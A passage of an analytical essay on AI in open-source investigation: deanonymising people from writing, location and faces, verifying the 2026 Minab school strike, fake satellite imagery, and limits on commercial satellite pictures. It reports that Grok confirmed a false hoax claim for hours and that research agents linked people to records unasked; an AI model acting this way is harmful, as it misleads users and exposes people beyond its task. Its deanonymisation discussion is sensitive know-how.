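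These results probably overstate the risk to someone who is trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page have not been careful about what they post. Some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts may also have been in the models' training data, but more reasoning effort improved the results, which suggests that memorization doesn't explain all of them.

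Precision falls further if most of the people sought have no second account. Suppose an attack correctly identifies 45% of people who have a match, and names a wrong account for 0.5% of them and for 0.5% of people who have no match. If everyone has a match, 99% of its answers are right. If only one person in 100 has a match, 47% are right. Searching for one launcher across a large area has the same problem.

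Lermen and colleagues conclude that when only one person in 10,000 has a match, their attack could still find 9% of the matches, with 90% of its answers correct. Their test was too small to establish this. That precision allows at most about one wrong answer per million people without a match, and they tested the attack on 5,000 such people. Even if it made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate could be as high as one in 1,700, and then fewer than 2% of its answers would be right.

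In the 2000s, researchers showed that they could match anonymous film ratings, which Netflix had released for a competition, to public reviews. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the hardest version of this task, with the fewest known ratings per person. The agents identified 79.2% of people, against 56.0% for an older method. They also sometimes linked people to records during harmless tasks without being asked, so someone could expose a person by accident while analysing a dataset for another purpose.

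Removing names from a text gives uncertain protection. Lermen and colleagues tried their agent on 33 scientists in partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published about the use of AI in research. They judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, though they had no certain way to check. But an earlier study that they cite found that language models struggled to name the parties in anonymised court decisions. *AgentDoxx* (2026) points out that researchers had tested AI tools for anonymising text only against models without web access, so it was unknown how well these tools resist an agent that can search.

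### From movements to a name

Very few people share the same combination of places and times. Suppose a phone company has 1.5 million customers and each mast serves 2,000 of them. Someone who knows that a person was near one mast at 8 a.m. has 2,000 candidates. If the others moved at random, only about three of them would also be near a second, distant mast at 1 p.m., and a third sighting would normally leave one. Identifying a real person takes a little more information, because people don't move at random. Couples live together, and colleagues share an office.

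de Montjoye and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, measured the effect in fifteen months of records from 1.5 million people. With hourly positions as precise as the phone company's antennas allowed, four points were enough to single out 95% of them. Blurring the data helped little, because uniqueness fell only as about the one-tenth power of the resolution. On that rule, data ten times coarser would keep about 79% of its uniqueness, and data a hundred times coarser about 63%.

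Anyone who has seen a person in four places, or has four dated posts showing where they were, can pick out that person's phone location record if it is unique, even though it has no name on it, and see where else they went. The address where the phone is kept at night often leads to a name through public registers, though it may lead to the wrong member of the household or to a block of 200 flats. I know of no study that measures how often this method names the wrong person when applied to phone data sold by brokers.

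Journalists have shown repeatedly that the method works on soldiers:

- In January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in places such as Syria and Afghanistan, where few other people used the app.
- Later that year Bellingcat and the Dutch outlet De Correspondent reported that another fitness app, Polar, displayed all of a user's workouts on one map. Someone who exercised at a base often also started runs at their front door. The reporters compiled the names of about 6,500 people at sensitive sites, many of them with home addresses.
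- In 2024 Wired, the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the news site netzpolitik.org obtained a free sample from a US data broker, with 3.6 billion positions from up to 11 million phones in Germany. Up to 189 of the phones had been inside Büchel, an air base where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons. The reporters followed phones from bases to homes and brothels.
- Le Monde found the Strava profiles of 26 US Secret Service agents the same year, and could sometimes work out from bodyguards' runs which hotel a president would use.

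Some of these people had taken precautions. A false name on a fitness profile doesn't hide the owner's identity if the runs start at their house, and a soldier who leaves their phone outside a base can still reveal where the gate is.

### New ability or less labour

AI mainly reduces the labour needed to identify people from their writing. Lermen and colleagues say their models use the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice. If an investigator takes three hours per account at $20 an hour, the agent cuts the cost of naming one person from $60 to a few dollars at most. A determined stalker would have spent the three hours anyway, so the change is greatest for mass searches, which hardly anyone could attempt before. Naming all 10,000 members of a forum would have taken about 15 years of one person's working time, but someone can now try it for $10,000 to $40,000.

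AI face search gives people a new ability. Looking at a billion faces for one second each would take a person about 32 years without sleep, and few people can reliably recognise strangers. Language models make face search more convenient by reading the pages it returns, as the Harvard glasses showed.

Location data needs the least AI of the three. Reporters found the soldiers with maps and ordinary database queries, and the capability came from the data brokers. AI can speed up the last step, matching an address and a routine to a name, by searching registers and social media.

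### Who gains

Police and immigration agencies gain most from face search, because they hold large collections of named photographs and can stop a person to check. The same systems can be used on people who have committed no crime. Biometric Update cites a Wired report that officers used the Florida system involved in the Dillon case to try to identify peaceful protesters, and that nobody audits it for misuse. US immigration officers have had an app since 2025 that compares a face with about 200 million pictures. At one false match per million comparisons, each search would return about 200 wrong people, so the app's accuracy depends heavily on its match threshold, which isn't public. Immigration agencies have also bought phone-location data and used it to find people to arrest, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2020.

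Foreign intelligence services can buy data from the same brokers as everyone else. They can also keep the data and later combine it with stolen records that contain names. In July 2023 a gunman killed Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander, during a run in a park in Krasnodar. A Strava account in his name showed regular runs there. No public evidence shows that the killer used it, but it illustrates how a fitness app can reveal when and where to find someone.

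A stalker usually knows the victim already and wants to find a new address or an account under another name. The LinkedIn test measures fairly closely how well AI can find such an account. The chance of finding a particular careful person's account is likely to be well below 45%, but a stalker can try again whenever the person posts more. Face search helps most when the victim is a stranger and the stalker has only a picture. If either method identifies the wrong person, that person may receive the threats meant for the victim.

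Journalists use all three methods to identify soldiers, officials and war criminals, and must be more careful, because a wrong name can ruin a life and lead to a lawsuit. For them, an answer that is right 90% of the time is a lead to check by other means. The Pillar, a US Catholic newsletter, showed less restraint in 2021 when it used purchased data from the dating app Grindr to expose a senior priest, Jeffrey Burrill, who resigned.

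Reporters also depend on anonymous sources. An editor can remove a source's name, employer and town from an interview and leave in the details that make the story worth printing, but an AI agent with web search can use those details to try to identify the source.

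## Whether AI helps verification more than it helps fabrication

A missile strike wrecked a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026. Outside investigators could not enter the city, and an internet blackout cut them off from most witnesses. They worked from satellite images and a few short videos, several of them from the Iranian state. Meanwhile, social media filled with AI-generated images of the war. The case therefore shows how well outsiders can establish facts when almost anyone can fabricate evidence.

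### The strike on the school in Minab

Old satellite pictures showed that the building was a school. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) traces the site back to October 2013, when a single wall with guard posts enclosed both the future school and the Revolutionary Guard compound around it. By October 2016, new walls separated the school from the compound, and the school had three gates of its own. Pictures from 2017 and 2018 show painted walls and grounds like those of other schools in the area. A picture from 1 December 2025 shows people in front of the building. The school also had a website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

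Amnesty's evidence also gives a rough time for the strike.

| Local time | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 28 February, 9:45 | US and Israeli strikes on Iran begin, according to US officials |
| 10:23 | A satellite picture shows the school and the compound undamaged |
| 10:45 | A missile hits the school, according to Iranian officials |
| 11:49 and 12:00 | Videos posted online show thick smoke from the direction of the compound |
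| 2 and 4 March | Satellite pictures show the school in ruins and damage to at least 12 structures in the compound |

The satellite picture and the first upload show, independently of either government, that the site was attacked between 10:23 and 11:49. Iranian officials gave a time within that window.

The pattern of damage was the first clue to who was responsible. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026), published four days after the strike, used Planet's images to suggest that a precision attack on the compound had also hit the school, possibly because of outdated targeting information. The Business Standard counted signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 m, which one stray missile could not have caused.

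The weapon was harder to identify until 8 March, when Mehr, an Iranian news agency, released a seven-second video of a missile hitting the compound. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) describes how Bellingcat's researchers matched trees, walls, power poles and cables in the video to satellite pictures. They also checked that the shadows fitted the time of the attack and looked for signs of editing or AI generation. *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (Brumfiel, 2026) placed the camera in a housing development under construction across the street. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control analyst, told Brumfiel that the missile looked like a Tomahawk and didn't resemble any known Iranian cruise missile. Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia and the Netherlands also own Tomahawks, but the United States was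 the only country in the fighting that did.

The video shows a missile hitting a different building, probably a clinic, while smoke already rises from the direction of the school, so it does not show the missile that hit the school. Amnesty could not verify which weapon destroyed the school. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* used the sun's position in two more videos to find that some time had passed between strikes. Iranian state television also showed missile fragments, and the New York Times found a US Defense Department code on them. Iran controlled the site and could have moved the fragments, so they are weaker evidence than the damage. Still, the school stood only 74 m from the nearest targeted building, and a different attacker would have had to hit it within a couple of hours of a US strike next door.

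President Trump said on 7 March that Iran had done it, because its weapons "have no accuracy whatsoever". The New York Times had published the contrary evidence two days earlier. Once the Tomahawk video appeared, Trump said that other countries had such missiles, and claimed without evidence that Iran did too. On 11 March, four days after his denial, The New York Times (2026) reported that the military's own preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform and accountability the next day. In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the official report until after the November elections.

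An investigation by Al Jazeera (2026) judged the targeting of the school probably deliberate, while the military inquiry blamed outdated data. The satellite pictures fit both explanations because they show where a missile landed, not what the people who aimed it believed. The pictures could not settle the death toll either. Iranian authorities reported 168 dead, a figure Amnesty could not check. They said at least 110 of the dead were children, but the breakdown Amnesty quotes, 66 boys and 54 girls, adds up to 120.

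### Testing Iran's pictures of US bases

At Minab, investigators had recent pictures from US companies. By the time reporters tried to count the damage to US bases, those companies had stopped releasing new pictures of the region, and the best ones available came from Iran. News agencies close to the Iranian state posted them to advertise successful strikes, so the reporters had good reason to suspect forgery. The Washington Post's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026) explains how the newspaper tested them:

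1. Reporters located 128 Iranian images and checked that each showed the place named in its caption.
2. They laid the images over the most recent detailed pictures from Planet, which were generally no later than 8 March. Roads, roofs and walls had to line up.
3. They looked for the same damage in pictures from Europe's free Sentinel-2 satellites. These record near-infrared light, in which burnt ground looks dark, as well as visible colours.

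Reporters confirmed 109 images and left out 19 because the Sentinel-2 comparison was inconclusive. They found no manipulated images. A separate search of Planet's images turned up ten damaged structures that Iran had not shown. The total up to 14 April was 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged.

This test works well for large damage but poorly for small damage. A burnt hangar 40 m square covers 16 Sentinel-2 pixels, while a hole 5 m across covers a quarter of one. A careful forger could therefore have added small craters to a picture of a base that Iran really had hit. The Post limited that risk by counting only one structure wherever it had no sharp picture of its own, even if the Iranian image showed several. Two outside analysts also checked the work.

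The images are less useful for judging how accurately Iran aimed. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, reviewed them and said there were no random craters to suggest misses. But Iran chose which pictures to publish and had little reason to include misses. Cancian also pointed out that US forces sometimes let a missile through when it is heading for something unimportant. The count therefore shows how much Iran damaged but is little help in estimating how many missiles it needed. US Central Command declined to discuss the findings in detail. A military spokesperson disputed that the damage was extensive but gave no specifics.

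### Where software does the work

In the published accounts of both investigations, people made the decisive comparisons. Software is more useful earlier, when there is too much material for people to look at. It can group clips of the same explosion and search for earlier copies of a video. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, an account by European broadcasters' fact-checkers, describes a viral clip of a supposed drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh that actually showed an earlier car accident, which an investigator could prove by finding the older upload.

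AI translation also saves time. Journalists identified Revolutionary Guard buildings next to the Minab school partly from signs in Persian, which a multimodal model can now read for someone who doesn't know the language. Errors in translation are easier to notice than errors in sorting, because a person can check a translated sign in minutes but nobody checks the clips that a program wrongly throws away.

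Automation has gone furthest in mapping damaged buildings. Ollie Ballinger's method, which *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2024) sets out, needs no neural network to compare radar echoes from before and after a war began. The program tests each 10 m pixel separately. In its standard form the test is

t = (M₂ − M₁) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where M₁ and M₂ are the average echoes before and after, s is the usual spread of the echoes, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pictures. With 30 pictures before and 5 after, the average has to shift by about 1.3 times the usual spread to pass at the 99% level. A house that turns to rubble easily does that. A railway station changes all the time, so its s is large and the same shift counts for less. For the same reason the method is less sensitive on the busy parts of an air base.

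The satellites pass in two directions and record two kinds of echo, which gives four values of t per pixel. The program keeps the largest. If the four were independent, about 4% of unchanged pixels would pass a 99% test by chance. The program then averages the pixels inside each building's outline, which removes some of these errors.

Ballinger compared the results with buildings that UN analysts had marked as damaged in high-resolution satellite images. AUC is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen damaged building higher than a randomly chosen undamaged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

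| City | Buildings | Damaged | AUC | Share of alerts correct | Share of damage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | 201,629 | 34% | 0.81 | 53% | 82% |
| Mariupol | 18,446 | 31% | 0.72 | 59% | 86% |
| Kharkiv | 107,976 | 0.85% | 0.82 | 25% | 32% |

The AUC is almost the same in Gaza and Kharkiv, but the map of Kharkiv is far less reliable because so few buildings there were damaged. The program found about 290 of some 920 damaged buildings in Kharkiv and wrongly marked about 880 others as damaged. The Gaza figure may understate the program's accuracy, because the program used radar images from the two months after the UN analysts' count, while the bombing continued. Some of the alerts counted as false were probably buildings destroyed after the count.

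Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* introduced a version of the damage map for Iran and the Gulf, and reports an AUC of 0.87 in a larger test on more than two million buildings in 30 cities. The map is free, whereas Ballinger calculated that photographing all of Ukraine once at high resolution would cost $13.9 million. It updates once or twice a week and misses damage to the sides of tower blocks. Bellingcat uses it to narrow the search, then confirms damage at sites such as the Valiasr Barracks in Tehran with optical images from Sentinel-2.

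The method has become accessible enough that a researcher trained only in political science applied it to Iran in a commentary from NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute. The researcher warned that the method isn't enough on its own, because choosing where to look and interpreting the result require knowledge of the region.

Conflict Ecology's *Building Damage Assessment Portal* (2026) uses a more sensitive radar technique, which compares the timing of the returning waves as well as their strength. In Lebanon it found 2,154 damaged buildings among 2,489,231, according to Dezeen's *Conflict Ecology uses synthetic aperture radar to analyse building damage in Lebanon*. A program that wrongly marked one intact building in a thousand would have produced about 2,500 false alerts, more than the total the portal found. The group must have set a much stricter threshold, so the map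 probably leaves out lighter damage. The BBC reported a similar number, over 1,400 destroyed buildings in Lebanon, though for different dates.

### Fake pictures of real events

People forged satellite pictures before generative AI existed. Russia published fake ones about the downing of flight MH17 in 2014, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026). AI has removed most of the skill and labour needed to make them. A forger can now take a genuine picture from Google Earth and have a program add smoke and rubble.

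Such fakes appeared in the four-day war between India and Pakistan in 2025 and became far more common in 2026. Shayan Sardarizadeh of the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, said on 4 March, five days into the Iran war, that the conflict might already have broken the record for viral AI-made pictures and videos. The best-known example came from the Tehran Times, a newspaper close to the Iranian state, which posted "before and after" pictures of a US radar supposedly destroyed in Qatar. The "before" picture was a Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain from February 2025. Cars were in exactly the same places in both pictures. DW counted over 950,000 views.

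Iran really had hit the Bahrain base. Genuine satellite pictures showed damage there, including to the white dome in the fake, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026). Several other fakes also depicted real events, and DW, Eurovision and Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* describes three of them.

| Fake | What had happened | What exposed the fake |
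|---|---|---|
| Satellite picture of burning oil fields in Qatar | Iranian missiles had hit Qatar's gas facilities | Visible mark from Google's Gemini; smoke wrong for the scale |
| Body of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, under rubble | US and Israeli strikes had killed him | Hidden watermark; visual errors |
| Bloodstained schoolbag, posted by Iran's embassy in Austria | Videos from Minab showed dozens of dusty backpacks, some apparently bloodstained | Hidden watermark |

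Exposing a fake doesn't disprove the event it depicts. But the embassy posted an invented picture when it had real footage to use, which gave anyone who wanted to doubt the massacre a reason to.

Other fakes showed events that never happened. One showed painted outlines of jets on an Iranian airfield, one of them apparently bombed in place of a real aircraft. Islam, writing for the fact-checking site Dismislab, found that a single post of the image had drawn more than 224,000 reactions. The coordinates printed on the image were gibberish. During a militant attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, pictures circulated showing the civilian terminal on fire, and the satellite company Vantor disproved them with its own picture of the building, according to an AFP report in Taipei Times (2026).

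Forgers have also posed as analysts. An account on X used stolen logos to impersonate MizarVision, a Chinese company that labels satellite pictures, and posted a black-and-white image of a Qatari refinery with plumes of smoke. The plumes were all at nearly the same stage because someone had copied one plume across the image. MizarVision replied that every X account in its name was an impostor. Such accounts harm real investigators by spreading false findings and by making true ones look fake too.

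The videos were often cruder than the pictures. The Belgian fact-checker Bram Vandendriessche said the debris in a clip of a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa in Dubai was "like something out of a cartoon", and blamed a slightly outdated AI model. Brumfiel observed in March that AI-made strike videos rarely include details of a specific place unless it is a famous landmark. That clue is unlikely to stay reliable, since a forger can give a generator real photographs of the place to start from.

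### Detectors and chatbots

A detector is a program that estimates how likely it is that AI made an image. One called ImageWhisperer gave the picture of burning Qatari oil fields a score of 73%. That score is the program's confidence about one image, not how often it is right. DW warned about false positives, in which a detector flags a genuine image as AI-made. A detector that did this to 5% of genuine images would have flagged five or six of the 109 that the Post confirmed. The Post would still have had to compare those with Sentinel-2 images, and a newsroom that trusted the detector would have discarded genuine evidence.

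Chatbots failed more visibly. After the Minab strike, X users asked Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, whether a photograph of the destruction was genuine. The photograph was real, but Grok answered that it was old. Other users claimed that it came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. According to Eurovision, Grok repeated its error for hours, called the news reports a hoax, and accepted unsupported messages from disinformation accounts.

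Users posted a false claim, the chatbot treated their posts as evidence for it, and the users then quoted the chatbot's answer as proof. A chatbot able to retrieve the satellite pictures of 4 March could have broken this cycle. AI is quickly getting better at identifying where a photograph was taken, but its performance remains uneven, and a confident wrong location can make a genuine picture look fake.

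### Watermarks and signed records

Fact-checkers exposed many of these fakes with SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to the images they make. In several cases the watermark survived reposting, so checkers could detect it in copies from social media. A positive result is strong evidence that Google's AI made or altered the image. A negative result proves little, because other companies' tools don't add Google's watermark and someone who runs a downloadable model can leave watermarking out. In the Bahrain case the detector reported that Google AI had generated "all or part" of the image. If a witness used Google's AI to sharpen a genuine photograph, the detector might flag that too.

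Signed records instead help confirm that a picture is genuine. The camera or satellite company computes a short number called a hash from the whole file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so the check fails. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, editing programs can add signed entries, for example to record a crop.

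If satellite companies signed their pictures and viewers expected it, the Tehran Times would have had to explain why its picture carried no signature. But websites often strip signatures when they compress images, screenshots don't preserve them, and most phones and cameras don't add them, so a missing signature means little. A valid signature shows only who signed the file, so Iran could have signed a forged picture of a US base as easily as a real one. A camera that signs its photographs would also sign a photograph of a forged image on a screen.

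Witnesses may have good reason to remove the record, because a signed file that identifies a device could lead the police to its owner. This is a danger in the Gulf states that detained people over pictures of drone attacks. Signing therefore suits companies and news agencies better than the residents who filmed the smoke over Minab.

### Whether fakes protect the guilty

Researchers worry that once people know about convincing fakes, a guilty party can dismiss true evidence as fabricated, a benefit they call the "liar's dividend". US officials could have tried this after the Minab strike, because the key video came from an Iranian news agency in a week when Iranian officials and media were posting AI-made pictures. Yet Trump's public answers didn't depend on calling the video a forgery. He blamed Iran's inaccurate weapons, then claimed that Iran might have Tomahawks, thereby accepting that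 a Tomahawk could have been involved. Hegseth rejected open sources in general and waited for the official investigation.

The claim of fakery came mostly from social media users, and Grok's answers supported it. It may have persuaded many people, but it didn't affect the military's investigators, who could consult their own records. In 2014, long before anyone could make such a video with AI, Russia claimed that a genuine video of the MH17 missile launcher had been filmed somewhere else. Officials have never needed good fakes to deny something, and at Minab they gained more time by withholding a report than by questioning a picture.

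This is one case, and its conditions favoured the investigators. The strike destroyed large buildings next to a military site, US companies were still releasing pictures in the first week, and sources inside the US government talked to reporters. A government would find it easier to dismiss a single phone video of soldiers shooting a prisoner if it controlled the only other cameras. The liar's dividend is likely to be largest for small events with one recording.

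### Checks that survive better fakes

AI has so far helped forgers most in the first hours after an event, when a picture only needs to look plausible. It has helped investigators most over the following weeks, when they can use software to search a whole country for damage. Forgers' early advantage will probably grow, because several of the checks that worked in 2026 depended on forgers being careless.

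Looking for visual mistakes will be the first check to stop working, because better generators remove warped buildings, cloned plumes and nonsense coordinates. Finding the original picture behind a fake works only when the forger leaves details such as the positions of cars unchanged. Matching a video to a place is still necessary because it immediately exposes recycled footage, but a forger with good satellite images of the place can pass this check. Checking shadows is no more reliable, because anyone can calculate where the sun was.

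The strongest check is a second sensor that the forger doesn't control. A forger can make a picture of a burning hangar in an afternoon, but can't put it into the European Space Agency's archive, and other people's copies of the archive's optical and radar pictures would reveal any change. Vantor's picture showed that Niamey's terminal was intact, despite the fakes. Accounts that repost the same image count as one source, however many there are. Agreement between separate sources is stronger evidence when they have opposing interests. At Minab, a video from Iran, pictures from US companies and a US general's statement that the Navy had fired Tomahawks in southern Iran all supported the same conclusion.

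Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* applied the same method to a government's claims in June 2025. Its journalists compared the Israeli military's videos with Google Earth and Maxar satellite images to map the Iranian nuclear sites under attack.

Independent sensors can help check a claim only if the damage is large enough to see and a satellite passes in time. If companies also withhold their sharper images, investigators may have to leave a claim unresolved for longer, as the Post did with its 19 images. When an event is too small for any satellite to detect, they depend on recordings by several unconnected people and on posts made before anyone knew the event would matter, like the early tweets about the MH17 launcher.

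## Whether restricting satellite imagery works

During the 2026 Iran war, US satellite companies held back new pictures of the Middle East so that Iran could not use them to aim at American troops. Investigators also lost access to these pictures. A restriction like this protects troops only if the attacker can't get similar pictures from someone else and the target moves before the pictures are released.

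### American controls since 1992

The 1992 law that let private firms run imaging satellites also gave the US government power over them. Every operator needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), under which the government can order the company, on national security grounds, not to collect or release pictures of a place. This power is called shutter control. According to CJR, such an order would be hard to fight in court because it would apply to a satellite operator and not to a news publisher, which largely avoids the constitutional protection of the press. The government has never formally used the power.

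In 2001 the US government restricted satellite images of Afghanistan by buying them. According to Kruczek (2026), in *When Washington Closes the Shutter*, the Pentagon's mapping agency signed the deal on 7 October, the day US air strikes began. It paid over $1.9 million for exclusive rights to every picture of Afghanistan that the Ikonos satellite had taken since 11 September. Ikonos was the only commercial satellite with a resolution of 1 m, so the deal took all commercial images of that quality off the market. Because the operator had made a profitable sale, news organisations had no government order to challenge. Reporters Without Borders called the deal "disguised censorship". It lasted about five months, and by then the early phase of the war was over.

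Nobody could repeat that purchase today. Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometres, so a single new image of the whole country at 30 cm resolution would cost about $54 million at LandInfo's list price. That would buy one supplier's imagery, taken once, without exclusive rights.

Since 1997, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment has barred US companies from selling satellite images of Israel that are sharper than those foreign companies sell. For more than two decades this meant a limit of 2 m per pixel, at which a 7 m tank is three or four pixels long. By 2012 Airbus and a South Korean supplier were selling sharper images of Israel to anyone who asked, but NOAA kept the limit until 2020, when it acknowledged that twelve companies in eight countries already offered images sharper than 2 m and lowered the limit to 0.4 m. For at least eight years, therefore, the rule put American companies at a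 disadvantage while hiding very little.

A licensing rule from the same year applied this lesson more widely by sorting satellite systems into three tiers. An operator whose pictures are substantially the same as those available from foreign sources falls into the lowest tier, and the government can't order it to limit its operations. For the other tiers, any order must cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary.

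These limits apply to orders. A request that a company accepts voluntarily has no legal limit on its area or duration, and officials don't have to publish it or defend it in court.

### Company policies over Gaza and Ukraine

Satellite companies had restricted pictures of wars before 2026. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Planet delayed its pictures of the territory by 30 days but still covered it extensively, according to *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026). Maxar, now Vantor, also limited its releases. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of pictures of its territory because Russia might use them.

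In 2025 the United States used satellite imagery to put pressure on an ally. When President Trump paused aid and intelligence to Ukraine, the government also suspended the country's access to the unclassified commercial images that Washington buys and shares. Cutting off one customer is more precise than a blackout for all customers, but it works only if that customer depends on the supplier. Ukraine also had radar images from ICEYE, though no public measure shows how much of the gap they filled.

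### The 2026 restrictions

Planet took a month to go from a short delay to an indefinite hold, and much longer to lift it.

| Date (2026) | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet delays new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours |
| 10 March | Planet lengthens the delay to 14 days and adds Iran |
| 4 April | Planet withholds pictures of the region indefinitely |
| 8 May | The United States sanctions three Chinese imagery companies |
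| Early July | Planet restores some access |
| 13 July | The European Union delays free pictures of one area of sea by 24 hours |
| Early October | A reseller reports that the restricted zones have shrunk |
| November | Access to Planet's pictures of the region is still only partial |

Planet's explanation for restricting imagery changed over three notices to customers. In the first, quoted in AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026), the company called the hold "temporary" and tied it to the safety of people on the ground, but did not say whether the government had asked for it. In the second, on the 14-day delay, Planet mentioned discussions with experts inside and outside government and the risk to allied personnel and civilians. In the third, it wrote that the U.S. government had asked all providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery"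 in a designated area.

Planet applied the third hold to pictures taken since 9 March. Under its 14-day rule, by 4 April customers should have been able to see pictures taken up to 21 March, so the company was also withholding nearly two weeks of pictures that were already due for release. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that Planet promised to release pictures case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest, and expected the policy to last until the conflict ended.

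Vantor says it decides independently what to restrict. It has long declined to distribute pictures of US or allied bases, and in a conflict it may limit who can order new pictures, or buy old ones, of places where allied forces are operating or that enemies are attacking. It told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. That is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that Washington had asked every provider, unless officials thought Vantor's existing policy already did what they wanted. In early March the company was still giving the press some sharp pictures of the region, mostly of damage to Iranian sites.

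Money helps explain why a request was enough. *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found satellite operators earning up to 59% of their revenue from US defence and intelligence agencies. The investigation also found gaps in imagery far from Iran, over Edwards Air Force Base in California and over Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan. The first four are or host US or allied bases that an enemy might watch, but the gap over South Sudan is harder to explain.

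The House Intelligence Committee's request for a new plan to regulate the government's satellite suppliers could formalise some of this. Ballinger and Toombs think it could give the authorities more leverage over distribution, according to Militarnyi. A condition written into government contracts could bind a company that the 2020 rule exempts from orders, but it could not bind a Chinese company.

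Access to imagery returned slowly and unevenly. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet was restoring its Middle East images. Two days later the United States resumed its attacks on Iran. In October *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, a notice from the US reseller Apollo Mapping, said that the zones where the company couldn't deliver sharp images had shrunk significantly in recent weeks. For six months those zones had included some places in Europe and North America.

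### Europe's 24-hour delay

The free European satellites were the obvious substitute, and Washington asked for their images to be delayed too. According to the Council of the EU's *Decyzja Rady (WPZiB) 2026/1716* (2026), US authorities made the request on 26 May, and the Council agreed on 13 July so that no foreign state or non-state actor could use the images against European or allied interests. The Sentinel-1 radar satellites and Sentinel-2 optical satellites still capture images of the area, but users get them 24 hours later. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) described the area as the Gulf, but the coordinates in the decision cover a smaller area of about 105,000 square kilometres of open water between Oman and Pakistan.

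Ships are the only targets in the zone, and the delay is long enough to make the pictures of little use for targeting them. The zone is about 450 km across at its widest, and an aircraft carrier at 30 knots covers some 1,300 km in a day, so a day-old picture barely narrows down where the ship could be. Sentinel pictures normally take 6 to 12 hours to go online, so the restriction adds only 12 to 18 hours. An investigator measuring an oil spill or counting tankers can usually wait that long. Geoawesome nonetheless asks how open these data are if security interests can delay them, and the restriction has no end date.

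### What a delay costs an attacker

The value of an old picture depends on how long the target stays put. If a target is equally likely to leave at any moment and stays for an average time T, the chance that it is still there after a delay d is

exp(−d / T).

The table applies this formula to four kinds of target. The average stays are assumptions for illustration, because armed forces don't publish real ones.

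| Target | Assumed average stay | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 96 hours | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters or fuel depot | 20 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | over 99% |
| Air-defence battery | 14 days | 99% | 93% | 75% | 37% |
| Parked aircraft | 4 days | 97% | 78% | 37% | 3% |
| Mobile launcher | 6 hours | 61% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Delaying the release of satellite images does not protect long-standing buildings, because an attacker can locate a headquarters using archived images or the labels on Google Maps. Even withholding new images indefinitely protects only recent changes, such as a hastily built shelter or a warehouse just converted into a barracks.

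A one-day delay removes nearly all of an image's value for targeting a mobile launcher, and the satellite fleet's ordinary delivery time removes much of it. Extending the hold from 96 hours to 14 days adds no further protection.

Parked aircraft benefit most from the longer delay, but the table somewhat overstates the benefit because different aircraft use the same parking places. If one refuelling plane leaves and another takes its spot, an attacker with an old picture still has the right coordinates. He doesn't know whether a plane is there today, but with enough missiles he may fire anyway.

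### Two weeks or indefinitely

Sam Lair, a weapons proliferation researcher, told CJR that a two-week delay in releasing images solves the targeting problem. He is right about launchers and mostly right about aircraft, but his claim is weaker for air-defence batteries, which may stay in place for weeks. An attacker who plans to strike the same base again can also use a two-week-old picture to see which shelters survived, where crews have put up new tents and how earlier missiles missed. Iran's strikes on US bases went on for months, so Iran could have learned from old images in this way.

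That argument for a longer hold applies to pictures of US bases. It is much weaker for pictures of Iran, because Iran can inspect the damage on its own territory from the ground. Planet's 96-hour hold covered the Gulf bases but not Iran, while the 14-day hold that followed four days later covered both. Unless allied troops were operating inside Iran, extending the hold to Iran kept little information from the Iranian armed forces and a great deal from outsiders.

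The dates in the Minab school investigation show how much the length of a delay matters. The first satellite pictures of the ruined school were from 2 and 4 March, and Trump denied US responsibility on 7 March. Under a 96-hour delay, the first picture would have come out on 6 March, the day before the denial. Lair's 14-day delay, though short for an army, would have held it back until 16 March, nine days after the denial and five days after the New York Times reported that the military's own inquiry blamed the United States.

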